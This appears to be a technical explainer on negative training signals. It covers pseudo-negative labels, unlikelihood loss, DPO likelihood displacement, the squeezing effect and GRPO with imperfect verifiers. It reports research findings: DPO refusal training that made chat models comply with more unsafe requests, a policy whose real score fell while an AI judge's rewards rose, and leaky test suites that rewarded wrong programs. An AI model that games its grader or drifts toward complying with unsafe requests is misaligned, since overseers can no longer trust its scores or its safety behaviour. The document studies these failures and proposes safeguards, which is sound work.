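| Pseudo-label | Probability of the class | Uncertainty of that probability |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ("this is a cat") | At least 70% | At most 0.05 |
| Negative ("this is not a truck") | At most 5% | At most 0.005 |

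UPS measures uncertainty by running the network ten times with random parts switched off and taking the standard deviation of the ten probabilities. A class that gets 1% in half of the runs and 4% in the others varies too much to get a negative label, even though its probability is always below 5%. UPS uses negative labels only for images without a positive one. After each round, it trains a new network from scratch and relabels all the images so that early mistakes don't build up.

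The uncertainty test helped more than the negative labels did. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 human labels, the network's error rate was 27.7% when it trained on the human labels alone and 22.6% when it also trained on all its pseudo-labels. Selecting pseudo-labels by probability alone lowered the error rate to 16.5%, and adding the uncertainty test lowered it to 8.1%. Removing the negative labels from the full method raised it to 9.5%. With 4,000 human labels, the negative labels changed the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

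Negative labels had a small effect partly because few images needed them. After ten rounds, 93% of the unlabelled images had a positive label. Of the other 3,371 images, 2,988 had negative labels, with an average of 6.6 each. A stricter pipeline would have dropped these images.

*Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation Using Unreliable Pseudo-Labels* (2022) applies a similar idea to single pixels. If a model gives "person" and "motorbike" similar probabilities for a pixel, the pixel can still serve as a negative example for other classes.

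### Which classes to rule out

*Semi-Supervised Learning with Pseudo-Negative Labels for Image Classification* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) trains two networks side by side without confidence thresholds. Each network predicts a class for an image, draws m other classes at random, and gives them to the other network as negative labels. If there are K classes and a fraction e of predictions are wrong, the chance that the m labels include the true class is e × m/(K − 1). With ten classes and 40% wrong predictions, that is 4.4% for one negative label and 13.3% for three. Three still worked best on CIFAR-10, with 94.0% accuracy against 92.9% for one, because the extra information outweighed the extra errors.

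Accuracy rose slightly, to 94.3%, when each network favoured marking as wrong the classes that its partner most often confused with the predicted one. This makes the labels more useful but riskier. If a network's wrong "cat" predictions are all really dogs, then "not a dog" is wrong as often as "cat" is. The formula holds only for a random draw, so it no longer applies, and the error rate is the same as with two classes.

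Xu and colleagues' method and UPS perform about equally well. With 4,000 human labels, Xu and colleagues' method reached 92.1% on one network design and 94.3% on another, while UPS reached 93.6% on both.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, use negative learning only for images that seem to belong to none of the known classes. Web searches return many such images. Their method first decides whether an image's label is clean by comparing it with the network's prediction and with the image's nearest neighbours. If the label seems wrong, the method compares the network's predictions for two altered copies of the image. Similar predictions suggest that the true class is one of the known ones, so the network trains towards a short list of the most likely classes. Very different predictions suggest that the image belongs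 to no known class, so the method takes the class that a running average of the network's past versions rates least likely and uses it as a negative label.

If an image really belongs to none of the classes, every possible exclusion is right. The experiments support reserving negative labels for these images. The training data had 80 classes, with images from 20 further classes mixed in and half of the remaining labels scrambled:

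| Treatment | Images that seem to belong to no known class | Other images with doubtful labels |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 59.9% | 59.6% |
| Short list of likely classes | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Negative label | 62.7% | 61.2% |

Each column shows test accuracy when only the treatment of that group changes. Negative labels gave higher accuracy than dropping the examples in both groups, but a short list of candidates did better still where the true class was among the known ones. The gain from negative labels also depended on the rest of the method. Sun and colleagues gained only 0.3 points from them in a simpler version without the terms that reward consistent predictions. The least likely class is a safe choice for a negative label, but the network usually gives it a probability near zero already, so training on that label changes little.

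### Rare classes and overconfident classifiers

A fixed threshold such as 5% can turn a lack of evidence into a negative label. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs show a rare bird, and that the classifier can't recognise it and gives it 1% every time. The classifier is perfectly calibrated for this class. But 1% is below the threshold, and steady predictions pass the uncertainty test, so any of these photographs without a positive label gets the label "not the rare bird". Those labels may be right 99% of the time, yet they include photographs of the bird itself, and none of them pushes the other way. In the next round, the bird's probability is likely to be lower still. (Rare correct answers face a similar danger in language-model training.)

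The probability should instead be compared with the class's share of the data. A prediction of 1% is strong evidence against a class that makes up 20% of the data, but it is no evidence either way for a class that makes up 1%. The number of classes matters for the same reason. With 100 equally common classes, a classifier that knows nothing gives each class 1%, so all of them fall below the 5% threshold, which Rizve and colleagues also used on CIFAR-100. If every class fell below the threshold, the negative labels would cancel out because they would push every class down equally, but they don't cancel when only the rare classes fall below it.

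Rizve and colleagues noticed that networks favour easy classes in the early rounds, so on CIFAR-10 they selected the same number of pseudo-labels for every class during the first ten rounds. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both balanced, with equal numbers of images in each class, so good results on them are weak evidence that the method is safe for rare classes.

Overconfidence produces wrong exclusions even when all classes are common. A classifier that mistakes a truck for a car may give "car" 98% and "truck" 1%. If the photograph is then labelled "not a truck", training lowers the probability of the true class further, which makes the same mistake more likely in the next round. UPS restarts the network each round and also softens its probabilities by taking the square root of the ratios between them. A class that was 400 times less likely than the favourite becomes 20 times less likely,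 so fewer classes fall below 5%. The uncertainty test catches other errors. In the first round, 72% of all pseudo-labels were right, compared with 77% of those chosen by probability alone and 95% of the positive labels that passed both tests.

An audit can check negative labels by counting how often the excluded class is the true one. Suppose that trucks make up 10% of the data, but 12% of the photographs labelled "not a truck". The labels are right 88% of the time, yet a photograph with this label is more likely to show a truck than one picked at random. The label is then weak evidence for "truck", and the trainer should drop it. An auditor needs to check about 1,000 photographs to tell 12% from 10%, so one who checks 50 and finds 44 correct labels could easily conclude that the labels are good.

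## Unlikelihood training and where the probability goes

When a label rules out one class in a ten-class classifier, nine alternatives remain. A language model has far more alternatives, because it writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability at each step. When a negative label lowers the probability of one token or response, others must gain, because the total is always 1. The label doesn't determine which ones gain, and some may be worse than the output the overseer rejected.

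### The loss and its gradient

Language models can use the same unlikelihood loss as image classifiers, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the unwanted token. A language model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Training lowers a logit if its gradient is positive and raises it if negative. The gradient is p for the unwanted token and −q × p/(1 − p) for any other token, where q is that token's probability.

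Suppose the unwanted token has a probability of 60% and there are two alternatives, with 30% and 10%:

| Token | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 60% | 0.60 | 36% |
| Likelier alternative | 30% | −0.45 | 51% |
| Other alternative | 10% | −0.15 | 13% |

The more likely alternative gains the most, going from three times to four times as likely as the other, so the update favours whatever the model already ranked second.

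This matters if the overseer only doubts the first token. Suppose the three tokens are the possible answers to a question and the policy is calibrated, so its first answer is right 60% of the time and its second 30% of the time. After the update, the second answer is the most probable, so the accuracy of the policy's top answer has dropped from 60% to 30%.

Some methods minimise log p instead, which amounts to running ordinary training backwards. The gradient for the unwanted token is then 1 − p:

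| Probability of the unwanted token | Gradient with −log(1 − p) | Gradient with log p |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood training pushes a token's probability down less as the token becomes rarer. Minimising log p instead pushes hardest on tokens the model already almost never produces, and it never stops because log p has no lower limit. The part of a DPO update that pushes down the response labelled "worse" also uses log p, but multiplies it by a weight that shrinks as the policy makes the response labelled "better" relatively more likely.

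### Do unlikelihood gradients explode?

Two papers warn that the unlikelihood loss causes exploding gradients. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points to the factor p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the unwanted token. This factor is 99 when p is 99%, and the paper concludes that the gradients of all the other tokens become about 100 times larger than in ordinary training. But the factor multiplies each token's own probability, and those probabilities add up to only 1%, so the gradients add up to −0.99. In general they add up to −p, so no logit gradient can be larger than 1 in size. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also describes gradient explosions, although its own appendix derives a gradient proportional to p.

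The loss grows without limit as p approaches 1. If the software rounds p to exactly 1, the loss is infinite and the update fails, so the code should cap p below 1 or compute 1 − p precisely.

A better reason for caution is that most tokens in a wrong solution are harmless, such as punctuation, grammar and the correct steps before the mistake, and the model is often nearly certain of them. If a wrong solution has 1,000 tokens at 99% probability each, ordinary training would push them up with gradients that total 10 in size, while unlikelihood training would push them down with gradients that total 990. No single gradient explodes, but together they can damage the model's command of language.

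Mu and colleagues multiply the unlikelihood loss by 0.0001. A weight that small is sensible, though their explanation for it is wrong. They trained small models on correct solutions to maths problems and applied the unlikelihood loss to 50,000 solutions that an automatic checker had rejected. Tripling the weight cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, from 35.4% to 26.7%. Raising it fivefold gave 30.2%, so accuracy didn't fall steadily as the weight increased.

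The unlikelihood loss also contributed little to Mu and colleagues' results. The same model averaged 20.2% over six benchmarks after ordinary fine-tuning, 26.2% when fine-tuned instead on correct solutions to which it assigned low probability, and 25.6% when the unlikelihood loss was added. After further reinforcement learning, the version with the unlikelihood loss scored 29.0% and the version without it scored 28.4%. For a model with 7 billion parameters, both versions scored 41.3%.

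### Targets that are reliably bad

The unlikelihood loss for language models dates from 2019, when models often got stuck repeating themselves. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) give an example of a model that lists "Spanish, Italian" a few times and then writes "Portuguese" until it runs out of space. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and penalised repetition in two ways. At each position in an article, the loss lowered the probability of words that had already appeared, except the actual next word. Later, the model wrote its own continuations, and the loss penalised any word that completed a repeated sequence.

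Unlikelihood training cut the share of repeated four-word sequences from 0.442 to 0.058 when the model always picked the most likely next word. With beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the best one, the share fell from 0.523 to 0.013. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose only from 25.64 to 26.72. Crowd workers preferred the new model's text to the original model's in 82% of comparisons.

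Repeats were good targets because they were very strong evidence of a fault. Repeated four-word sequences were about 74 times as common in the original model's writing as in human text, where their share was 0.006. No one had to judge the text to find them. Welleck and colleagues also trained the model on the correct next word throughout, so the probability taken from repeats could shift to that word.

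An output that an overseer merely doubts is a much worse target for unlikelihood training. Suppose an unsure overseer rejects 55% of bad outputs and 45% of good ones. The likelihood ratio of a rejection is only about 1.2, and if half of the outputs are good, 45% of the penalised ones will be good.

These errors also don't cancel out. If labels on preference pairs are right half the time, the updates that raise and lower an output's probability balance on average. A rule that lowers the probability of every output the overseer doubts has no opposing update, so the policy learns to avoid whatever the overseer finds hard to judge.

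### Unlikelihood against other ways to use bad text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested unlikelihood training on a broader set of faults. They trained small models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, and automatic scorers rated each sentence or line of code. One set of models learned to avoid offensive text, another to avoid personal information such as phone numbers, and a third to follow a style guide for Python code. Unlikelihood training applied the ordinary loss to text with good scores and the unlikelihood loss to every token of text with bad scores.

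Unlikelihood training greatly reduced offensive text but only slightly reduced personal information and style errors. When another model searched for prompts that would provoke bad outputs, the unlikelihood model was the hardest to provoke into offensive text and the easiest to provoke into revealing personal information. But the model trained to avoid offensive text became very inaccurate at predicting the last word of a passage. Unlikelihood training also had the lowest scores of all the methods on a test of programming ability.

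One likely reason is that the loss penalised whole sentences. In "Call Maria on 555-0142", only the name and the number are personal information, but the loss also lowers the probability of "Call" and "on".

Conditional training was the best method overall, and it doesn't push down the probability of any text. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, trains on all the text in the ordinary way, and asks for "good" text when the model is in use. The model's average offensiveness score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary training, and it did about as well on other language tasks. Korbak and colleagues mention later work that got good results with markers on only part of the data. A trainer could therefore leave the marker off text the overseer is unsure about, and the model would still learn from it.

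### Finding the tokens at fault

*Negative Self-Distillation* tries to lower the probability of only the tokens that belong to bad reasoning, without using an overseer. The model solves a maths problem, then describes a careless student who would get it wrong, such as one who skips a certain check. Two frozen copies of the model assign probabilities to the solution's tokens, one with this description and one without it. If a token is more probable with the description, the method penalises it in proportion to the difference.

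Like a likelihood ratio, this rule compares a token's probability in careless work with its probability in ordinary work, so a low or high probability alone doesn't trigger a penalty. A comma might have a probability of 99.0% without the description and 99.2% with it, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. The probability of a word that begins a premature conclusion might rise from 20% to 50%, a difference of 30 percentage points.

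The method also replaces −log(1 − p) with 1/(2 − p), whose gradient, p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at about p = 0.67. If the policy still gives the comma 99% and the word 20%, the push on the word is over 700 times stronger than the push on the comma. Under the plain unlikelihood loss, the push on the comma would be five times stronger than the push on the word. A further term keeps the policy close to the original model. Without this term, training collapsed after about 120 steps.

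When answering without a separate reasoning phase, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters gained 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points in average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks. When the 4-billion-parameter model reasoned first, it gained 3.0 points, and more than half of that came from one benchmark.

The penalised tokens may not have been mistakes. Pei and colleagues also replaced the careless student with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage, and this worked about as well. The trained model used self-correcting words such as "Wait" about twice as often as before, so part of the gain may come from more checking in general rather than from avoiding particular errors.

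### Likelihood displacement

Pushing an output down can also hurt when a preferred output is paired with it in training. DPO's loss falls whenever the gap between the two log-probabilities grows, even if both outputs become less likely. Suppose the preferred response drops from 40% to 20% and the rejected one from 30% to 1%. The preferred response goes from 1.3 to 20 times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss improves a lot. But the total probability of all other responses rises from 30% to 79%.

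Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They showed both kinds with single-word answers to the question of whether the model agrees with a statement:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
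|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | Mostly variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% to 44% | "yes" and "Yeah", and variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and variants of "sure" |

The largest fall was harmless because "yes" means the same as "Yes", so the size of a fall doesn't show whether it did damage.

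If training could set each token's logit separately, "No" would always gain probability, because DPO would raise its logit by as much as it lowered that of "Never" and leave "Yes" alone. But a logit depends on two lists of numbers, one for the text so far and one for the token, and training changes the list for the text, which all tokens share. Suppose each token has two numbers, one for negativity and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the text's numbers in the direction of the difference, (−0.5, −1). This changes the logit of "Never" by −1.75, that of "No" by −0.5 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but the shift away from negativity lowers the logit of "No" and raises that of "Yes".

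According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), some researchers have concluded that DPO always lowers the preferred response's probability. The mathematics behind this conclusion applies to responses drawn at random from the original model, whose average log-probability can't rise when the policy changes. Preferred responses aren't drawn at random, because someone chose them, and Razin and colleagues found sets of preference pairs on which the preferred responses' average log-probability rose.

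### Training for refusals that produced fewer of them

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred one. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them.

Training with DPO was meant to make the models refuse more often, but it made them refuse less. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Similar drops occurred on requests outside the training set. Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. Choosing one refusal over another is much like choosing "No" over "Never", and the probability that refusals lost went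 to responses that complied.

This changes the advice on evenly split judgments. If an overseer is unsure because two responses are nearly the same, the trainer should drop the pair, since training on either label can do harm. Refusal rates fell about as much when Razin and colleagues chose between similar responses at random, so neither keeping nor reversing the labels would have helped. Judging the labels by accuracy alone would miss this harm and show only that they were useless.

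### A score for similar pairs

To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. At every position in a response, the model has an internal list of numbers that represents the text so far. Let S⁺ be the sum of these lists over the preferred response and S⁻ the sum over the rejected one. The score is

S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺,

where the dot multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results. If S⁺ is (3, 1) and S⁻ is (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If S⁻ is (−1, 3), the score is 0 − 10 = −10. A higher score means that the responses are more alike to the model and predicts more displacement.

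Razin and colleagues tested this prediction by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the groups with higher scores always had more displacement. They also tried two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one response into the other and the similarity of the internal lists at the end of the two responses, but neither predicted displacement. The score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, so they corrected for length before using it to filter data.

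Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but with more than that the rate fell again. Adding an ordinary training loss on the preferred response also raised the rate, though less than filtering did.

Discarding 85% to 95% of the data leaves little to train on. For refusal training, a rule that keeps more of it might be to drop only the pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply, since these tended to have the highest scores. Razin and colleagues didn't test that rule, and it would miss similar pairs in tasks without such clear categories.

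### The squeezing effect

Displacement comes from responses that are too similar. A different problem occurs when the model would hardly ever write the rejected output. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect and attributes it to badly applied gradient ascent. Minimising log p amounts to gradient ascent.

Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and the trainer pushes down the last one:

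| Answer | Before | After one step with log p | After one step with −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 79.9% | 70.0% |
| Second | 20% | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| Third | 9.9% | 6.2% | 9.9% |
| Pushed down | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

With the log p loss, the top answer gained almost 10 percentage points, although the unwanted answer had only 0.1 to lose. The rest came from the second and third answers, which no label had marked as wrong. The loss raises each other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability, so the top answer's logit rises most. If the third answer is the right one, the policy is now less likely to produce it, and training is less likely to reveal that it works. The unlikelihood loss changes almost nothing, because its gradient is proportional to the unwanted answer's probability, which is only 0.1%.

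In DPO, the upward push on the preferred response partly offsets this. If each logit moved separately, then at the first position where the responses differ, the two pushes would cancel exactly for every token except the two that differ. Later tokens in the rejected response follow different text from those in the preferred one, so only the downward push applies there.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, study the problem in models that handle both images and text. They argue that most rejected responses become very unlikely during training but still produce sizeable gradients. DPO's own weight falls too slowly to prevent this. If the policy already gives the label a probability of 90%, the update still has a tenth of its full strength.

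Their remedy multiplies the rejected response's part of the loss by a "cooling weight",

1/(1 + e^(−(ℓ − ℓ₀)/τ)),

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the response's tokens, ℓ₀ is a cut-off and τ sets how sharply the weight changes. With ℓ₀ = −3 and τ = 1, a response whose tokens have a typical probability of 37% (ℓ = −1) gets a weight of 0.88. One whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.25% (ℓ = −6) gets 0.05. Zhang and colleagues also use rejected responses that the current policy wrote, which are less likely to be absurdly improbable, and they add a preparatory stage of training. On MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images, the full method scored 74.6%, compared with 71.1% for DPO. They credit the cooling weight with most of the improvement.

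### How the effect of a negative push changes during training

The squeezing calculation covers a single update with no positive training alongside it. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) argue that it can be a poor guide to a whole training run. They collected the finished model's responses to prompts outside the training set. Then, at earlier checkpoints, they measured whether the positive and negative parts of the next update each moved the model towards or away from those responses.

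When training used only negative examples, the updates moved the model steadily towards its final responses. So the model settles on particular replacements even when the labels only mark outputs as wrong.

In DPO, the role of the negative updates depended on the prompts and the stage of training. On prompts like those in the training data, the positive updates did most of the work. On related but different prompts, the positive updates led the way early in training while the negative ones pulled back, and later the two swapped roles. Removing the negative part early lowered the model's win rate, as did removing the positive part late, so a pull away from the final responses can still be useful. In two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, the negative updates pulled back throughout, which may keep the policy trying alternatives. (Displacement can occur in GRPO too.)

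Wang and colleagues used these results to design "controlled DPO" (cDPO, unrelated to conservative DPO), which starts with only the positive part and shifts gradually to the negative part. It beat ordinary DPO on every model they tested, up to 8 billion parameters. But the schedule looks risky for doubtful labels, because it can end with purely negative training, when no positive examples offset mistaken rejections. The measurements also don't distinguish good replacements from bad ones, because an update scores positively if it moves the model towards its final responses, even if those responses comply with unsafe requests.

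### Safeguards and what to log

The most effective safeguard is to choose the negative examples carefully. A trainer should lower the probability only of outputs from a group that an audit has found to be mostly bad, and should repeat the audit as the policy improves. If a better answer is available, training on it at the same time directs the lost probability toward it.

DPO's training loss does not reveal displacement. Suppose the preferred response's log-probability falls from −40 to −55 while the rejected response's falls from −45 to −90. The loss improves because the gap has grown from 5 to 35, but the preferred response is now about 3 million times less likely. Logging the two log-probabilities separately makes the drop visible. Zhang and colleagues log both on held-out examples and use the results to decide when to stop training.

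| Quantity to log | Warning sign | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of held-out preferred and rejected responses, separately | Both fall | Drop similar pairs, or add an ordinary loss on the preferred response |
| Kinds of response in a fresh sample, such as refusals and compliance | An unwanted kind becomes more common | Stop, and inspect the pairs that produced it |
| Probability of the top answer, and accuracy | The first rises but the second doesn't | Remove negative examples that are already unlikely, or replace log p with −log(1 − p) |
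| Probability of the negative examples when training uses them | Close to zero | Collect new ones from the current policy |
| Share of the negative gradient that falls on tokens above 90% | Most of it | Lower the weight, or penalise fewer tokens |
| Distance from the original model | A sudden jump | Strengthen the anchor to the original model |
| Share of audited negative examples that are good | It rises | Stop using that group |

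Falling log-probabilities are a reason to read the policy's responses, because the lost probability may have gone to harmless paraphrases. A sample of 400 responses to unsafe requests estimates a refusal rate near 74% to within about 4 points, which is easily precise enough to detect a fall to 33%. The sample should also include responses to harmless requests, because the remedies can make the policy refuse those too.

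## Negative rewards and overseers that are wrong on balance

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of outputs. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new outputs throughout training and an overseer grades them. If the overseer approves bad outputs more readily than good ones, Youden's index (J) is negative and the policy gets worse. J is the share of good outputs the overseer approves minus the share of bad outputs it approves.

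### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for tasks such as maths and programming, where software can check the answers. It repeats four steps for each prompt:

1. The policy writes a group of outputs, often between 8 and 32.
2. The overseer gives each output a reward, for example 1 for approval and 0 for rejection.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
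4. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

If the overseer approves two of eight outputs, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The approved outputs get an advantage of 1.73 and the rejected ones get −0.58. A reward of 0 therefore acts as a penalty whenever other outputs in the group got a higher reward. If the overseer approves all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

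### Why the sign of J decides the direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose it approves a share t of good outputs and a share f of bad ones, so J = t − f. If a share b of the policy's outputs are bad, the average reward is

q = t(1 − b) + fb = t − Jb.

A good output earns t on average, which is Jb above the group's average. A bad output earns f, which is J(1 − b) below it. After division by the standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)), the gap between the average advantages of good and bad outputs is

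J/σ.

Since σ is always positive, the sign of J decides which kind of output gains probability. In a simple model with one good and one bad output, b changes at a rate of

−η × (J/σ) × [b(1 − b)]²,

where η is the learning rate. A positive J shrinks the share of bad outputs and a negative J makes it grow.

Swapping the rewards means giving 0 for approvals and 1 for rejections. Good outputs then earn 1 − t on average and bad ones 1 − f, so J becomes (1 − t) − (1 − f) = −J. The standard deviation doesn't change, so every advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. A swap therefore helps if J is negative and does equal harm if J is positive.

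The table works through one case of each sign, with 10% good outputs:

| | J = +0.5 | J = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs approved | 80% | 30% |
| Bad outputs approved | 30% | 80% |
| Average reward | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Advantage of a good output | +0.94 | −1.04 |
| Advantage of a bad output | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Advantage of a good output after a swap | −0.94 | +1.04 |
| Advantage of a bad output after a swap | +0.10 | −0.12 |

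The overseer in the middle column was wrong in 77% of its approvals. GRPO still improves the policy with its verdicts, because the overseer approves good outputs more often than bad ones. Reversing only the approvals would give every output a reward of 0 and stop training, while reversing every verdict would train the policy to write bad outputs.

Many pipelines also penalise the policy for moving away from the original model. In Rad and colleagues' model, such a penalty keeps a negative J from driving the share of good outputs to zero, but training still settles at a point worse than where it started.

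### Coding experiments with artificial errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. Unit tests graded the programs, and the software then changed some of the results at random to reach chosen error rates. After two passes through 10,239 problems, they measured how many of 594 other problems the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs:

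| J | Bad programs approved | Good programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. Swapping the rewards in the run with J = −0.1 would have given J = +0.1, for which the theory predicts slow improvement instead of collapse.

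However, the model collapsed much faster than the formula predicts, so a slightly negative J can do much more damage than its size suggests. The formula predicts that, at the start of training, a J of −0.1 moves the policy about 15 times more slowly than clean rewards do. Yet the model lost 12.6 points while the clean run gained 8.0. Rad and colleagues suggest that programs too long for the length limit may be partly responsible. The software gives these programs zero reward even if they were on the right track, which lowers J further as the outputs get longer.

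The two rows with J = 0.3 also need a different explanation from the one in the paper. Rad and colleagues say that the better result with false rejections supports their theory, but the part they cite describes the end of a long training run and predicts faster progress without false rejections. Their formula for the start of training does predict the observed order. With 87% bad programs, J/σ is 1.56 when all errors are false rejections and 0.68 when all are false approvals, because false approvals make the rewards vary more.

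*Rate or Fate?* predicts that errors slow training without changing where it ends, as long as J is positive. The experiments were too short to confirm this, since none of the noisy runs had caught up with the clean one by the end.

### Is a J of zero really neutral?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, they took each group of outputs and, with probability p, reversed all of its test results together. This flips the sign of each advantage in the group, so the average update is 1 − 2p times its normal size. J is also 1 − 2p.

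| Groups reversed | J | Average test score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.487 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.890 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

At reversal rates up to 30%, the reversals lowered scores by at most about 2 points, although the margins of error allow for losses of about 4. At 50%, the average late score was below the untrained model's, but the four runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Their best scores during training averaged 0.599, which is above the untrained model's score.

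A second experiment makes the J = 0 result look even stranger. In it, Plesner and colleagues drew false approvals and false rejections separately for each group. With both rates at 50%, the verifier couldn't tell right from wrong, yet the model reached a peak score of 0.781. That is 12 points below the clean peak of 0.900 but 29 points above the untrained model's 0.487, a gain that verdicts with a J of zero can't explain.

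Part of the gain probably came from a separate penalty of −0.25 for outputs without a code block, which the experiment never reversed. Even when the test results were worthless, this penalty taught the model to finish its answer and present it as code, which the untrained model often ran out of space to do. The separate draws also disturbed training less, because they reversed a quarter of the groups rather than half. In another half, they made all the test results identical, so those groups gave no signal about correctness. The 0.781 is also an optimistic figure, because it comes from the best checkpoint of a single random seed. Anyone who estimates J should include every part of the reward and compare the result with both the untrained model and clean training.

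J can also change during training as the policy changes. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted whether a program would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's real score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final real score was 0.869. Each result comes from one run, and the real scores were measured on different problems from the training problems the judges graded. Still, the falling score is a reason to repeat audits during training.

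### A positive average can hide failing tasks

GRPO compares an output only with other outputs for the same prompt, so its training signal depends on J within each prompt. An average over many prompts can hide prompts with a negative J. Suppose J is +0.8 on 90% of prompts and −0.6 on the rest. The average is +0.66, but on one prompt in ten, training pushes the policy towards bad outputs. Swapping the rewards on those prompts would help, but swapping them on every prompt would push the policy towards bad outputs on the other 90%.

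Pooling the outputs from all prompts before computing J can be misleading even if no prompt has a negative J. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 90% good outputs, and half are hard, with 10%. An overseer can tell which prompts are easy but doesn't look at the outputs, and it approves 90% of them on easy prompts and 10% on hard ones. Overall, it approves 82% of good outputs and 18% of bad ones, so the pooled J is +0.64. But J is zero within each prompt, so GRPO learns nothing about quality.

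Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured what happens when real test suites are unreliable on particular tasks. These errors persist because a weak suite passes the same wrong program every time. Zhang preregistered the main analyses and trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems, one with rewards from the original tests (about three per problem) and the other with rewards from automatically generated tests (about 105 per problem).

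On problems outside the training set, the version with the weaker tests ended only 0.20 percentage points behind, and the study could rule out a gap above 0.75 points. But on the 77 training problems that an earlier check had marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2.1% on the other training problems. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one approved program, all the approved programs failed the larger set, so training made only failing programs more likely.

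This did so little damage partly because weak tests rarely have a negative J. They approve too many wrong programs but still approve the right ones. A suite that passes nearly all correct programs and 60% of wrong ones has a J of about +0.4. Most of the groups in which only false approvals earned a reward probably contained no correct program, so training on them mainly moved probability from some wrong programs to others. Some of the approvals counted as false were also right. Zhang examined all 2,821 and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong programs, while many of the rest had failed because of faults in the larger test set.

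The share of false approvals didn't grow over 400 training steps, or over 800 steps with two other models. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. These were small models and short runs, though, so the result doesn't rule out a stronger policy exploiting the gaps.

Checking each task before training takes little compute. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The ranking of problems by this count closely matched their ranking by false approvals during training, with a correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 problems would remove about half of the false approvals.

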